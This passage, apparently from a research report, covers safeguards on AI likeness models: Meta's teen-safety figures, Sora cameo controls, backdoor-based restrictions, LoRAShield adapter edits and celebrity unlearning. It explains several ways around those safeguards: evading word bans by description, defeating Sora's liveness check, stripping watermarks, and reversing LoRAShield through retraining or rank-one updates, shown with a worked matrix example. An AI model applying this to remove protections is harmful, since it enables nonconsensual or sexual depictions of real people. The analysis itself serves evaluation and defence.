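Meta also offered a number. Sexual content, it said, made up 0.02% of the responses that Meta AI and AI Studio gave to users under 18 over a 30-day period, as Dataconomy's *Meta AI caught in unsafe conversations with underage users* (2025) reports. That is one response in 5,000, counting every answer about homework or football. It depends on two quite different things:

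$$\text{share of sexual replies} = \text{share of replies to an attempt} \times \text{failure rate per attempt}$$

Leaving aside sexual replies that nobody asked for, sexual content will be a tiny share of replies if few teenagers try to get it, even when the safeguard usually fails. In later tests, Meta recorded a 66.8% failure rate for prompts about child sexual exploitation, according to Axios' *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*, which cites a report dated June 6, 2025 that came out in a court case. Those tests concerned AI Studio, not the celebrity voices, and testers chose the prompts to provoke failures. Even at that failure rate, sexual content would be only 0.02% of all replies if about 0.03% of them answered an attempt. The 0.02% figure is therefore compatible with a safeguard that stops most attempts and with one that stops hardly any.

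The figure also covers only minors, whereas Meta's assurance that nobody would use the actors' personas for sexting presumably applied to users of any age. It combines text with speech, and the licensed voices with chatbots unconnected to any actor. Bell could not work out from it how often, if ever, uses of her voice had broken the terms of her licence outside the Journal's tests.

Meta was in a good position to tell her, because producing the figure required some way to label replies as sexual and count them by the age on the account. It could presumably have used the same records to count these replies for each licensed voice. Game companies under the SAG-AFTRA agreement must already give performers a usage report. A similar clause for an assistant could require the company to report how many requests it refused and completed in each excluded category. The count would miss whatever the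 labelling missed, but it would be specific to the actor's own voice.

On May 27, 2025, the attorneys general of South Carolina and 27 other states wrote to Meta about children's safety, not the actors' rights (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025). They asked whether the company had removed safeguards to allow romantic role-play and whether minors could still engage in such role-play, and gave Meta two weeks to answer.

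### Cameos on Sora

OpenAI's Sora app, released on September 30, 2025, gave people much more control over the use of their likenesses. Sora generated short videos with sound from written prompts. Users could record a "cameo" (which OpenAI later called a "character"), a reusable likeness of their face and voice, and let other people put it in videos. A cameo was an informal, scope-limited licence that millions of people could grant without a lawyer.

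Sora at first let owners limit who could use their likeness: only themselves, people they approved, friends, or everyone. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025), the app notified owners when someone used their cameo, and they could approve the use or delete the video. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* adds that owners could revoke access at any time and that the controls extended to drafts other users had made. This is considerably better than receiving a studio's report 90 days after release, or being told nothing, as Meta's actors were.

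None of these settings limited what a permitted user could do. If owners opened their cameo to everyone, people could make it do almost anything, according to Mashable's *OpenAI's Sora 2 adds tools to prevent unauthorized deepfakes* (2025). Some owners wanted this, and *Forgiveness Before Permission* gives the example of the boxer and influencer Jake Paul, who opened his cameo to the public.

OpenAI added content restrictions on October 5 after complaints about abusive videos. Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, said that owners of a likeness could now block political content, for example, or ban particular words. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings more control to Sora* reports that they could also set style guidelines for their likeness. The actor with the video game licence also wants to keep her face out of politics. Peebles acknowledged that the restrictions would need work, and *Sora provides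 better control over videos featuring your AI self* reports that OpenAI would keep trying to make them "even more robust".

Banning a word is a poor way to ban a subject. Sora would refuse a prompt that mentioned Hitler, but users got around this by describing his appearance, Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media. A cameo owner who bans a politician's name could have the same problem.

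OpenAI's *Sora 2*, a document on the model's risks and safeguards, describes a combination of safety classifiers, which are models trained to sort material into allowed and forbidden. A classifier that checks the finished video can detect a person's face even if their name isn't in the prompt. It can also detect a campaign rally if the video looks like one, but it could still miss a speech like the game rebel's.

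### Misuse that breaks no stated rule

The journalist Katie Notopoulos opened her cameo to everyone and later found that a stranger had made a video in which she appeared pregnant. A typical rule would not forbid anything in the video. She recognised it as fetish content when she saw that the stranger's profile consisted entirely of videos of pregnant women. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, describes a wider pattern of fetish videos, without nudity, of women who had opted in to the feature.

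Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called the problem seemingly intractable because there are so many fetishes and it is hard to imagine a classifier that could cover them. He is right about a classifier that examines one video at a time, because Notopoulos's video, unchanged, would have been unremarkable in a family comedy.

But she did identify the misuse, using information that OpenAI also had. A filter that also considers an account's history can treat the account's first video of a pregnant woman differently from its fortieth. Only a host can build such a filter, because a model on someone's own computer has no record of what other people made with it, and its user can delete the record of their own requests.

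Account history can also mislead a filter, since a shop that sells maternity clothes would have much the same profile as an account misusing cameos in this way. If misuse is rare, even a low error rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose that one cameo video in 1,000 is misuse of this kind, and that a filter catches 90% of it while wrongly flagging 1% of everything else. Out of 100,000 videos, it would catch 90 of the 100 bad ones and flag 999 of the others, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct. An operator could have people check the flagged videos, or send them to the cameo's owner, who has the strongest motive to look and may recognize misuse at once.

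OpenAI later chose a broader rule. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* describes additional restrictions meant to limit major changes to a person's appearance and prevent embarrassing uses. Such a rule might well have stopped the video of Notopoulos, because applying it does not require knowing the video's purpose. It would also hinder an actor who had agreed to play a pregnant woman or to age forty years during a story. A consumer app can accept that limitation more easily than a film studio can.

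OpenAI could not see what happened to a video after a user downloaded it, just as Narrativ could not with a finished advertisement. The user could also copy the voice from the clip with other software, without returning to Sora.

### False identities and removed marks

The cameo settings protected a person only if that person had set them. To verify the user's identity, Sora scanned their face and ran a liveness check, meant to confirm that a real person was in front of the camera. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, said it had defeated this check within 24 hours. According to Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes*, the company's researchers used public footage of chief executives and entertainers from earnings calls and interviews, and succeeded with every likeness they tried.

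OpenAI replied that the researchers had "built a sophisticated deepfake system" and that the company was continually strengthening Sora against such misuse. Reality Defender's chief executive, Ben Colman, said that "any smart 10th grader" could work out the tools. His company profits from alarm about deepfakes, and the phrase "every likeness" leaves the number of people unclear. Still, OpenAI disputed how easy the attack was but did not deny that it worked.

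Passing the check let an impostor enrol as the victim. The other safeguards then serve the impostor, who chooses who may use the likeness, writes the restrictions and receives the notifications. The real person gets no notice, because the app treats her as having already consented. Actors are especially exposed because interviews are part of their job. A studio that licenses a replica directly can avoid this weakness by dealing with the performer or her agent, but an app with a million downloads in its first five days could hardly do that.

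OpenAI was stricter with software developers. *Sora 2 API*, a post on its developer forum, quotes the rules for the API, the interface through which other companies' programs could send requests to Sora. In October 2025, the API did not allow developers to generate real people, and it rejected uploaded images that contained human faces. It also did not offer cameos, so developers could not fake a person's consent to one.

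OpenAI relied on marks for videos that left the app. At launch, every video carried a visible logo and C2PA metadata, a signed record of a file's origin. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* tested three websites that remove the logo, and all three did so cleanly within seconds. Rachel Tobac, who runs a security company, told the outlet that other tools could also break the metadata. An AI video with no visible mark, showing a woman proposing to a stranger on a train, got almost 5 million likes on TikTok.

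OpenAI also said it kept internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora with high accuracy. These tools might still work after the logo is removed, because they compare a video's pictures or sound with what Sora has produced. But someone has to find the suspicious clip and bring it to OpenAI. Even an intact logo would do little to help a cameo owner prove misuse, because videos she had approved carried the same logo.

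### Withdrawal and closure

A host can withdraw a likeness from all its users at once, as OpenAI did in October 2025. Sora users had been making videos of Martin Luther King Jr., who had never recorded a cameo. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* that the company paused everyone's ability to recreate him after his daughter Bernice A. King complained of "demeaning, disjointed" uses of his image. The family did not need to sue or identify any user, but they did have to find the videos first. *Forgiveness Before Permission* criticises OpenAI for leaving that search to individuals and estates. The pause also stopped respectful uses.

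A few months later OpenAI withdrew every likeness at once by shutting down Sora. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives April 26, 2026 as the closing date for the website and app, and September 24 for the API. Users could export their data, and after any final export period OpenAI would permanently delete everything associated with their use of Sora. Someone who had recorded a cameo therefore had a clearer promise of deletion than Lehrman and Sage, whose voice models may have become an asset that a bankruptcy trustee could sell.

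The promise set no date for the deletion and could cover only what OpenAI held. Users could export content they had created, which could well include videos of somebody else's cameo. While the app was running, the cameo's owner could have found such a video and deleted it. After the closure, the owner could not delete the exported copy or see the list that would have shown it existed.

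## LoRAShield and the removal of forbidden uses from a downloadable model

Sora's users could withdraw a cameo for as long as the service ran. Anyone who publishes a downloadable likeness model gives up that power immediately, because users keep their own copies. Any technical limit on the model's use therefore has to be built into the file.

Two research groups have tried to build such limits into add-ons for image models. Both target visible content, such as nudity or blood, because changing the weights cannot restrict use by client or purpose.

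### Trigger words in a textual inversion

A backdoor is a hidden link between a trigger in a model's input and an output chosen by whoever trained the model. Attackers usually plant backdoors to sabotage a model, but in 2023 Wu and colleagues used them to restrict one. The owner of a textual inversion lists the words to forbid and picks a harmless preset picture, such as a red teapot. Training then minimises a loss with two terms:

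$$v_* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_\theta(y)) \rVert_2^2\right] + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t^{(i)}, t, c_\theta(y \oplus w_i)) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary textual inversion objective, which makes the new word $S_*$ reproduce its subject. In the second term, $w_i$ is one of $N$ forbidden words, $\oplus$ adds it to the prompt, and $z_t^{(i)}$ is a noisy version of the preset picture for that word. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the restriction. If training succeeds, the prompt "a photo of $S_*$" produces the subject, but adding "on fire" to it produces the teapot instead.

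Wu and colleagues tested this on four kinds of misuse taken from OpenAI's content policy, including a fake picture of the Eiffel Tower on fire and sexual images of a person. Human inspectors judged whether each picture matched the forbidden prompt. The share that did not match was 2% to 23% with an ordinary textual inversion and 99% to 100% with the backdoor. The position of the forbidden words made little difference, and "fire" alone triggered a backdoor trained on "on fire".

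However, the owner has to think of the words to forbid, and the file has little room for them because the new word consists of only 1,280 numbers. When Wu and colleagues forbade three words and gave each its own preset picture, an alarm clock and an elephant statue came out in the shape of the teapot. Longer lists also made the permitted pictures worse, which matters more than flaws in pictures that only replace forbidden ones. The owner has to add the restriction during training, which requires the original photographs, so a website that hosts other people's files could not add it later.

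*THEMIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the method, sorted the forbidden words into groups of synonyms and assigned each group one preset picture. Three groups, for burning, rebellion and catastrophe, had protection rates of 94% to 100%. Unlisted synonyms also triggered the backdoor, though less reliably the further their meaning was from a listed word. Misspellings such as "fyre" and "jeil" still produced harmless pictures 89% to 95% of the time.

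Other backdoors are much more fragile. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a hostile textual inversion that made the phrase "beautiful car" produce a chow chow dog. Leaving out one letter ("beautful car") cut the attack's success rate from 100% to zero, probably because the attack had added the exact phrase to the model's dictionary and the misspelt phrase didn't match the entry. In *THEMIS*, the misspelt word passes through the text encoder, which gives it numbers close to those of the correct word.

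Protection rates of around 90% are low for a model that people run at home, because they can generate as many pictures as they like. If a particular misspelling gets past the protection 11% of the time, and each attempt is independent, ten attempts have a 69% chance of producing at least one forbidden picture.

Wu and colleagues also tested two kinds of retraining. After they trained the base model further on sexual images, the backdoor still worked 96% of the time. They also used the protected word to generate permitted pictures and trained the word further on them, which barely affected the backdoor. They explain that the word already reproduced those pictures, so the training error was tiny and so were the updates. This second test is therefore weak, and an attacker could instead use a few of the same pictures to train a new word that had never contained the backdoor.

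Wu and colleagues exclude that attack by assumption, reasoning that someone able to make their own textual inversion would have no need to download one. But in another of their tests, the attacker trains a new word for the forbidden content and uses it alongside the protected word. The resulting pictures showed the forbidden content but not the Eiffel Tower, so Wu and colleagues count the attack as a failure.

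### How LoRAShield edits an adapter

LoRAShield, which Chen and colleagues published at the data-mining conference KDD in 2026, works on LoRA adapters and needs no photographs. An owner uploads an adapter, for instance of her own face, and names the concepts she wants to block. A platform she trusts edits the adapter and publishes only the edited version. An attacker downloads that version and runs it on software of their choice, but doesn't have the photographs it was trained on. In the running example, the actor's agency could use the same procedure to block nudity before it gives the adapter to the game studio.

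The edit changes the layers through which a prompt influences the picture, called cross-attention layers. The text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. Matrices in each cross-attention layer turn those vectors into keys, which help decide where in the picture a word applies, and values, which determine what it contributes there. Let $W_0$ be one of these matrices in the base model and $D = BA$ the adapter's correction to it. LoRAShield looks for an edited correction $\hat{D}$ that makes the following quantity small:

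$$L_{\text{align}} = \lVert c_t (W_0 + \alpha \hat{D}) - c\,(W_0 + \alpha D) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $c_t$ is the vector for the forbidden concept, written as a row, $c$ is the vector for a safe concept, and $\alpha$ is the adapter's strength. When the loss reaches zero, the edited layer gives the same output for "nude" as the original layer gave for the safe concept. The formula includes the base matrix $W_0$ because the forbidden content mostly comes from the base model. An adapter trained on ordinary headshots contains no nudity to delete, so the edit changes the adapter so that it cancels the base model's response to the forbidden concept whenever the adapter and base model run together.

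Pursuing that goal alone could damage everything else the adapter does. Chen and colleagues therefore add a preservation loss, which penalises any departure from the original correction:

$$L_{\text{pre}} = \lVert \hat{D} - D \rVert_2^2, \qquad L = L_{\text{align}} + \eta L_{\text{pre}}$$

A larger $\eta$ protects the permitted uses better and leaves more of the forbidden one in place.

So far the edit covers one word, and an attacker can choose another. Chen and colleagues assume that words with similar meanings have nearby vectors, which is roughly true of good text encoders. Ideally the edit would hold for the worst vector within some distance of $c_t$, but searching for that vector at every step is expensive. They search for the worst small change to the weights instead:

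$$\min_{\hat{D}} \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \tau} \lVert c_t (W_0 + \alpha \hat{D} + \delta) - c\,(W_0 + \alpha D) \rVert_2^2$$

The substitution works because the layer multiplies the prompt vector $c_t$ by the edited matrix $M = W_0 + \alpha\hat{D}$. If a synonym shifts the prompt vector by $e$, the layer's output shifts by $eM$. A change $\delta$ to the weights shifts the output by $c_t\delta$, and setting $\delta = c_t^{\top} e M / \lVert c_t \rVert^2$ makes the two shifts equal. An edit that withstands every weight change up to size $\tau$ therefore also withstands every rewording whose equivalent $\delta$ is no larger than $\tau$. The guarantee doesn't cover rewordings that require a larger $\delta$.

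To reach some of those, the platform asks a language model for five synonyms and five antonyms of the forbidden concept. The synonyms replace $c_t$ and the antonyms replace $c$, so for nudity the safe target might be "clothed". If a concept has no usable antonym, the method uses the vector for an empty prompt.

LoRAShield makes all these changes to the full matrix $\hat{D}$. Chen and colleagues argue that updating $B$ and $A$ directly would be unstable, because each factor's update scales with the size of the other. But the adapter file stores only $B$ and $A$, so the platform has to compress $\hat{D}$ back to the original rank $r$. It uses singular value decomposition to write $\hat{D}$ as a sum of rank-one pieces and keeps the $r$ largest, which makes the result as close to $\hat{D}$ as a rank-$r$ matrix can be.

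The whole edit takes ten optimisation steps, about 14 seconds and 0.23 GB of graphics memory. At that speed, a single processor could edit 100,000 existing adapters in roughly 16 days, which is realistic for a large website.

### Results on ordinary and hostile prompts

Chen and colleagues tested LoRAShield on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two popular variants of it, DreamShaper and Realistic Vision. They used four adapters. Two reproduce styles, pixel art and 3D rendering, and the other two depict a cat and Donald Trump. Trump was the only real person in the main tests, and the pictures used to train his adapter came from an image model. The forbidden concept was "nude" for the styles and "bloody" for the cat and Trump. Each test used 500 pictures from 50 prompts.

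The test for the style adapters used NudeNet, a nudity detector. Across the three base models, the unedited adapters scored between 0.28 and 0.74 and the edited ones between 0.02 and 0.13. The best result was for the 3D style on DreamShaper, which fell from 0.63 to 0.02. Chen and colleagues checked the pictures that NudeNet still flagged and found many false alarms, so the true figures are probably somewhat lower.

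Nobody ran a comparable detector for blood, so the evidence on Trump comes from CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. The score for the forbidden concept fell by 1.4 to 3.0 points for his adapter, compared with 3.7 to 7.2 points for the two styles. The smaller drop does not prove that the edit was weaker, because blood and nudity may start from different levels on this scale. It also doesn't show how many pictures of him were still bloody.

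Chen and colleagues tested the case that would worry the actor most by downloading an adapter of a real actress from Civitai, a website where people share image models, and editing it. After the edit, a prompt that had produced sexual images of her no longer did. They show example pictures but give no counts, so the evidence that LoRAShield prevents nude images of an actual person is much weaker than readers might infer from the nudity scores. They also mention political and defamatory images among the dangers of shared adapters but did not measure either.

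The permitted uses still worked well after the edit. CLIP scores for harmless prompts changed by less than 0.6 points in every test. On one measure of visual difference, the edit changed the pictures less than a new random seed would have for all four adapters, and on another measure this was true for all but the cat adapter. Chen and colleagues also removed hair colour, a necklace and a head gesture from one adapter, one after another. This is encouraging for an actor with several exclusions, although here too they relied on example pictures.

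They then tested the edited 3D-style adapter with four sets of hostile prompts from earlier research. All four sets produced much less nudity than with the unedited adapter. But most of these prompts came from ready-made lists. An adaptive attacker would search for prompts that work against the particular edited file, and could do so at home for as long as they liked.

The worst-case weight changes and the synonyms are meant to defend against prompts that avoid the forbidden word, but there is little evidence that they help. The edited adapter had a nudity score of 0.02 and a CLIP score of 14.60 with neither addition, and 0.00 and 14.20 with both. In the main experiment, however, the full method scored 0.02 and 15.53 on the same adapter and base model, so the difference between experiments was at least as large as the improvement from the additions. The CLIP scores also come from prompts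 that contain the forbidden word, so they don't measure how well the additions work on prompts that avoid it.

*TINA* (2026) raises a more general doubt about erasing concepts through text, arguing that a model can retain visual knowledge of a concept and reproduce it without any prompt. It studies base models from which developers have removed a concept. LoRAShield leaves the base model unchanged and mostly edits how text affects the image, so the doubt seems to apply at least as strongly to it.

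Chen and colleagues also adapted the method to Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model with a different design. Each edit took about 30 seconds and nearly 1 GB. They report scores only for the edited adapters, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

### Undoing the edit in a two-by-two example

A small example shows what the edit does to a matrix and how little it takes to reverse it. Suppose the permitted prompt is $p = (1, 0)$ and the forbidden prompt is $q = (0, 1)$. The layer's output also has two numbers, which measure how much of the actor's face and how much forbidden content the picture contains. Let

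$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_0 + D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying a matrix by $p$ picks out its top row, and multiplying by $q$ picks out its bottom row. The base model alone can produce the forbidden content but not the actor's face. Her adapter adds her face to the output for both prompts. With the adapter added to the base model, the permitted prompt gives $(1, 0)$, her face alone, and the forbidden prompt gives $(1, 1)$, her face with the forbidden content.

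The alignment loss asks for the forbidden prompt to give $(1, 0)$ as well. Changing one entry of the adapter achieves this:

$$\hat{D} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_0 + \hat{D} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new $-1$ cancels the base model's $1$, but this edit leaves out the preservation loss. With that loss included, the best edit leaves $\eta/(1+\eta)$ of the forbidden content in place, or about 9% for $\eta = 0.1$.

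Compression can restore more of the forbidden content. The original $D$ has rank one, since its rows are identical, but $\hat{D}$ has rank two. Reducing $\hat{D}$ to rank one restores about 28% of the forbidden content and weakens the actor's face under the permitted prompt from 1 to 0.72. Compression did little harm to the adapters in Chen and colleagues' tests, which had rank 128, but an adapter of rank 8 would have much less room for the edit.

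Now suppose that someone adds a third matrix, of rank one:

$$U = q^{\top} (0, 1) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_0 + \hat{D} + U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The forbidden prompt gives $(1, 1)$ again. The permitted prompt still gives $(1, 0)$, because $pU = (p \cdot q)(0, 1) = (0, 0)$. $U$ therefore reverses the edit without damaging the likeness. $U$ contains no information about the actor, so someone can make it without her photographs or her original adapter.

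Ordinary training produces updates of just this kind. If a training example pairs the forbidden prompt $q$ with a desired output $o$, and $M$ is the current matrix, the gradient of the squared error is

$$\nabla_M \lVert qM - o \rVert_2^2 = 2\, q^{\top} (qM - o)$$

This is a rank-one matrix along $q$, so a training step changes the response to the forbidden prompt but not the response to $p$. Real prompts overlap, and a real network has many interacting layers, so retraining an actual adapter would also disturb some permitted pictures. Still, the example shows that the edit itself does nothing to resist retraining.

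### Merging and adapter strength

Merging adds another matrix too, except that somebody else trained it for another purpose. If the second adapter's correction is $E$, the forbidden prompt in the example gives $(1, 0) + qE$. Whatever the second adapter adds under that prompt comes through in full, so the outcome depends on what the attacker merges. Chen and colleagues combined the 3D-style adapter with each of five popular adapters from Civitai, on DreamShaper, and measured nudity:

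| Second adapter | Original adapter | Edited adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Clothing adjustment | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Background | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Clothes | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Pose | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Celebrity | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Four of the five adapters made nudity much rarer when the original adapter was unprotected, so they were weak attacks. One of these four, the clothes adapter, still raised the edited score from 0.02 to 0.06. Only the clothing-adjustment adapter made nudity more common with both the original and the edited versions. It raised the edited score to 0.08, which is still far below 0.70. That is a good result against one adapter that people actually use. An adapter trained specifically to produce the forbidden content would be closer to the matrix $U$, and none of the five seems to have been made for that.

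An attacker can also turn the adapter down. If the edit is exact at full strength, then at a lower strength $s$ the forbidden prompt gives

$$c_t (W_0 + s\hat{D}) = (1 - s)\, c_t W_0 + s\, c\,(W_0 + D)$$

which is a blend of the base model's uncensored response and the safe one. In the two-by-two example, $s = 0.4$ gives $(0.4, 0.6)$, so most of the forbidden content returns but most of the actor's face goes. The real adapter did better than that. Chen and colleagues tried five strengths from 0.2 to 1, and nudity stayed low from 0.4 upwards. They add that attackers have a reason to keep the strength high, since a weak adapter gives a poor likeness. This is a sound argument for portraits, where a picture that no longer resembles the actor does her much less harm. The test used the 3D style, though, so nobody measured at what strength a face stops being recognisable.

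### Retraining and the argument from cost

Chen and colleagues include retraining among the attacks they consider, but they set it aside in one sentence without testing it. The appendix they cite there covers a different problem, running adapters on a base model they weren't made for. No independent attack on LoRAShield seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so nobody has published a measurement of how much further training the edit can survive.

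LoRAShield assumes that the attacker has no photographs of the owner. This is unrealistic for an actor, whose photographs are easy to find, and an attacker who has them can train a new adapter without touching the edited one. Even without them, he could try to restore the forbidden content by training the edited adapter on examples that show other people. This might make the face look less like the actor's, much as the Eiffel Tower disappeared when Wu and colleagues' attacker introduced a second word. A fairly inexpensive experiment could test whether the likeness would be lost before the edit failed. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) examines a similar question for base models, namely whether erasing a concept removes the ability to draw it or merely suppresses it.

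Chen and colleagues concede that an attacker could train a new adapter on pictures generated by the protected one, but they reply that LoRAShield still makes misuse harder and so deters casual offenders. This is plausible for someone who downloads an adapter, types a crude prompt and gives up when it fails. Chen and colleagues produced forbidden images with Civitai's online generator, using adapters that people had uploaded for harmless purposes, so crude prompts are a real part of the problem. Stopping them would be worthwhile, since LoRAShield needs only 14 seconds of computing per adapter.

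However, anyone who already trains adapters as a hobby can defeat the edit with little effort. Chen and colleagues trained their own test adapters in 500 steps. Only one person has to do this, because a restored adapter is an ordinary file that others can download and use with no skill. The deterrent therefore depends on whether the platform can recognise and remove restored copies, which it can't do for files that people exchange elsewhere. The edit protects an owner even less if they once published the unedited adapter, because anyone who kept a copy can use that instead.

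Even if someone deliberately removes the edit, it might still help the actor in court, for instance in claiming the extra damages that New York allows for knowing misuse. A studio that had to retrain her adapter to make it produce a nude scene would find it hard to claim it had misunderstood the licence, provided she could show that the scene came from her adapter.

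## Unlearning a person and the effect of further training

LoRAShield blocks some uses of the actor's likeness but leaves the likeness in the adapter. When the licence expires or she withdraws her consent, the studio should no longer be able to generate her likeness at all. How hard it is to remove that ability depends on which weights encode her face.

If an actor's face is in a separate LoRA adapter, the studio can delete that file and leave the base model exactly as it was before. The only remaining risk is that copies of the adapter survive. Removing her is much harder if the studio trained one shared model on footage of its whole cast, because her footage may have slightly changed any of the weights. Retraining the shared model without her footage would certainly remove her, but the studio would have to pay for the whole training run again. If the studio added her adapter to the base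 weights and saved the sum $W_0 + \alpha BA$ as a new model, it can still subtract the adapter as long as someone kept $BA$ and nobody has trained the new model further. An actor can avoid most of these problems with a contract clause that requires the studio to keep her likeness in a separate adapter.

If an actor is famous, the base model may already be able to depict her. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on images from across the web, and *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur et al., 2024) cites a test in which a face recogniser identified the right person in more than 99% of the model's celebrity portraits. Anyone with such a model can depict her without the licensed adapter. If the adapter is to be the only source of her likeness, someone must first remove her likeness from the base model.

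Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen person or concept. Researchers who work on image models also call it concept erasure. (It makes less sense for zero-shot voice cloning, where the weights may contain nothing of the actor because her voice arrives with the user's clip. The developer would have to make the system refuse or alter her voice in particular.)

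### ESD: training a model away from a name

ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, needs no photographs of the person. It exploits the way image models follow prompts. At each step of generation, the model predicts the noise in the picture twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the two predictions points towards whatever the prompt describes, and the software pushes the picture that way. ESD trains the model to push in the opposite direction when it reads the person's name. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the training target, which in simpler notation is

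$$\text{target} = n_{\text{empty}} - \eta\,(n_{\text{name}} - n_{\text{empty}})$$

Here $n_{\text{empty}}$ and $n_{\text{name}}$ are the noise that a frozen copy of the original model predicts in the same picture, with the empty prompt and with the name to forget. The bracket is the direction towards the person, and $\eta$ sets how hard to push away from it. Training adjusts a second copy of the model until its prediction for the name matches the target. If the original predicts $(3, 1)$ for the empty prompt and $(3, 5)$ for the name, the bracket is $(0, 4)$. With $\eta = 1$ the target is then $(3, -3)$, so the name now steers the picture away from the person's features as strongly as it used to steer towards them.

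ESD has two versions. ESD-X changes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-U changes the other layers and so suppresses the concept more broadly. This difference matters a great deal when someone trains the model again.

### UCE: solving for the new attention weights

UCE, or unified concept editing, doesn't train at all. It treats each cross-attention matrix as the unknown in a least-squares problem and solves for it directly. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, give the general objective for methods of this family. For one erased name, with text vectors written as rows, it is

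$$\min_{W'} \; \lVert e W' - a W \rVert_2^2 + \sum_j \lVert p_j W' - p_j W \rVert_2^2$$

The vector $e$ stands for the person's name and $a$ for a harmless anchor such as "a man" or "a woman". The $p_j$ are concepts to preserve. The first term makes the new matrix $W'$ respond to the name as the old matrix $W$ responded to the anchor, and the second keeps the responses to everything on the preserve list. Setting the derivative to zero gives

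$$W' = W + A^{-1} e^{\top} (a - e) W, \qquad A = e^{\top} e + \sum_j p_j^{\top} p_j + \lambda I$$

where the small constant $\lambda$ penalises unnecessary changes and ensures that $A$ has an inverse. The row vector $(a - e)W$ is the shift from the person to the anchor. Any other prompt vector $x$ receives the same shift multiplied by the number $xA^{-1}e^{\top}$, so that number measures the collateral damage.

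With an empty preserve list, vectors of length one and a tiny $\lambda$, the number is roughly the cosine similarity between $x$ and $e$. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues, 2026) measured such similarities between names inside Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder and reported 0.506 for Scarlett Johansson and Natalie Portman. If the vectors that reach the attention layers are about as similar, erasing Johansson would move Portman roughly halfway to the anchor. Adding Portman to the preserve list would bring her number close to zero. But each text vector has only 768 components, so the edit can satisfy at most 768 independent constraints exactly, and there are many more actors than that.

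UCE is much faster than ESD. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) timed both methods on the concept "parachute". UCE took 1.4 seconds and changed 1.8% of the parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.4, while ESD took almost three and a half hours and changed 76%. But ESD erased the parachute from 90% of the pictures, compared with 70.5% for UCE.

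### Measuring erasure and damage to lookalikes

Testing only whether a model has stopped drawing an actor is not enough, because a model that can't draw any face would pass. Researchers therefore check at least three things: whether the person's name still produces the person, whether synonyms and descriptions do, and whether everything else still works. The third check is particularly important when erasing people, because a studio that erases one performer still needs the model to generate her colleagues.

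Shivam and colleagues tested this on eight celebrities, each with four related public figures, such as Emma Stone and Natalie Portman for Scarlett Johansson. One of their scores uses a face-recognition model to measure how much the target's face changed and subtracts the change in the related faces. UCE scored 0.543 and ESD 0.138. On a similar score from CLIP, ESD scored higher, 0.262 to 0.198. The CLIP score also depends on backgrounds and clothes, so the face score is the relevant one for an actor.

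The best result on both scores, 0.636 for faces, went to Shivam and colleagues' own method, which leaves the weights alone and edits the prompt's internal representation as the model runs. It splits each word's representation into many features, most of them zero, and works out the direction $\hat{d}$ that separates prompts naming the person from other prompts. For a word with features $z$, it then computes

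$$z' = z - s\,\max\big((z - \mu) \cdot \hat{d},\, 0\big)\,\hat{d}$$

where $\mu$ is the average for other prompts and $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1. A word that doesn't point towards the person stays as it was. At full strength, a word that does point towards her loses exactly that component, so the edit can't overshoot.

After the edit, the targets' faces had an average similarity of 0.160 to those generated by the unedited model, compared with 0.760 for the related people. The target average needs careful interpretation because the software found no face in 20.8% of the target pictures. Even before editing, Stable Diffusion drew some of the eight target celebrities so inconsistently that their similarity across prompt templates was only about 0.15, so a low score after the edit proves little for them. The comparison also used generated portraits instead of photographs, so it measures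 distance from the unedited model's depiction of each person.

This kind of editing suits a host because each new person needs only about 925 KB of stored statistics, and the host can turn the edit on when consent ends and off if the person signs a new licence. Shivam and colleagues say the edit isn't tamper-resistant, since anyone who runs the model themselves can leave it out.

Descriptions of a person are a problem for every method that starts from a name. "CEO of Tesla" produced a signal along the target direction 63% as strong as Elon Musk's name did. For an actor, the equivalent might be the title of her best-known film and the character she played. Pham and colleagues address this by erasing the name in many contexts, such as "Henry Cavill waving", instead of on its own. They report roughly 50% better celebrity erasure, as scored by a GPT model. They also show that erasing a broad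 target can damage related concepts. Erasing "man" makes a model worse at drawing women, because the model uses much of the same information about faces and bodies for both words.

### Revival by unrelated training

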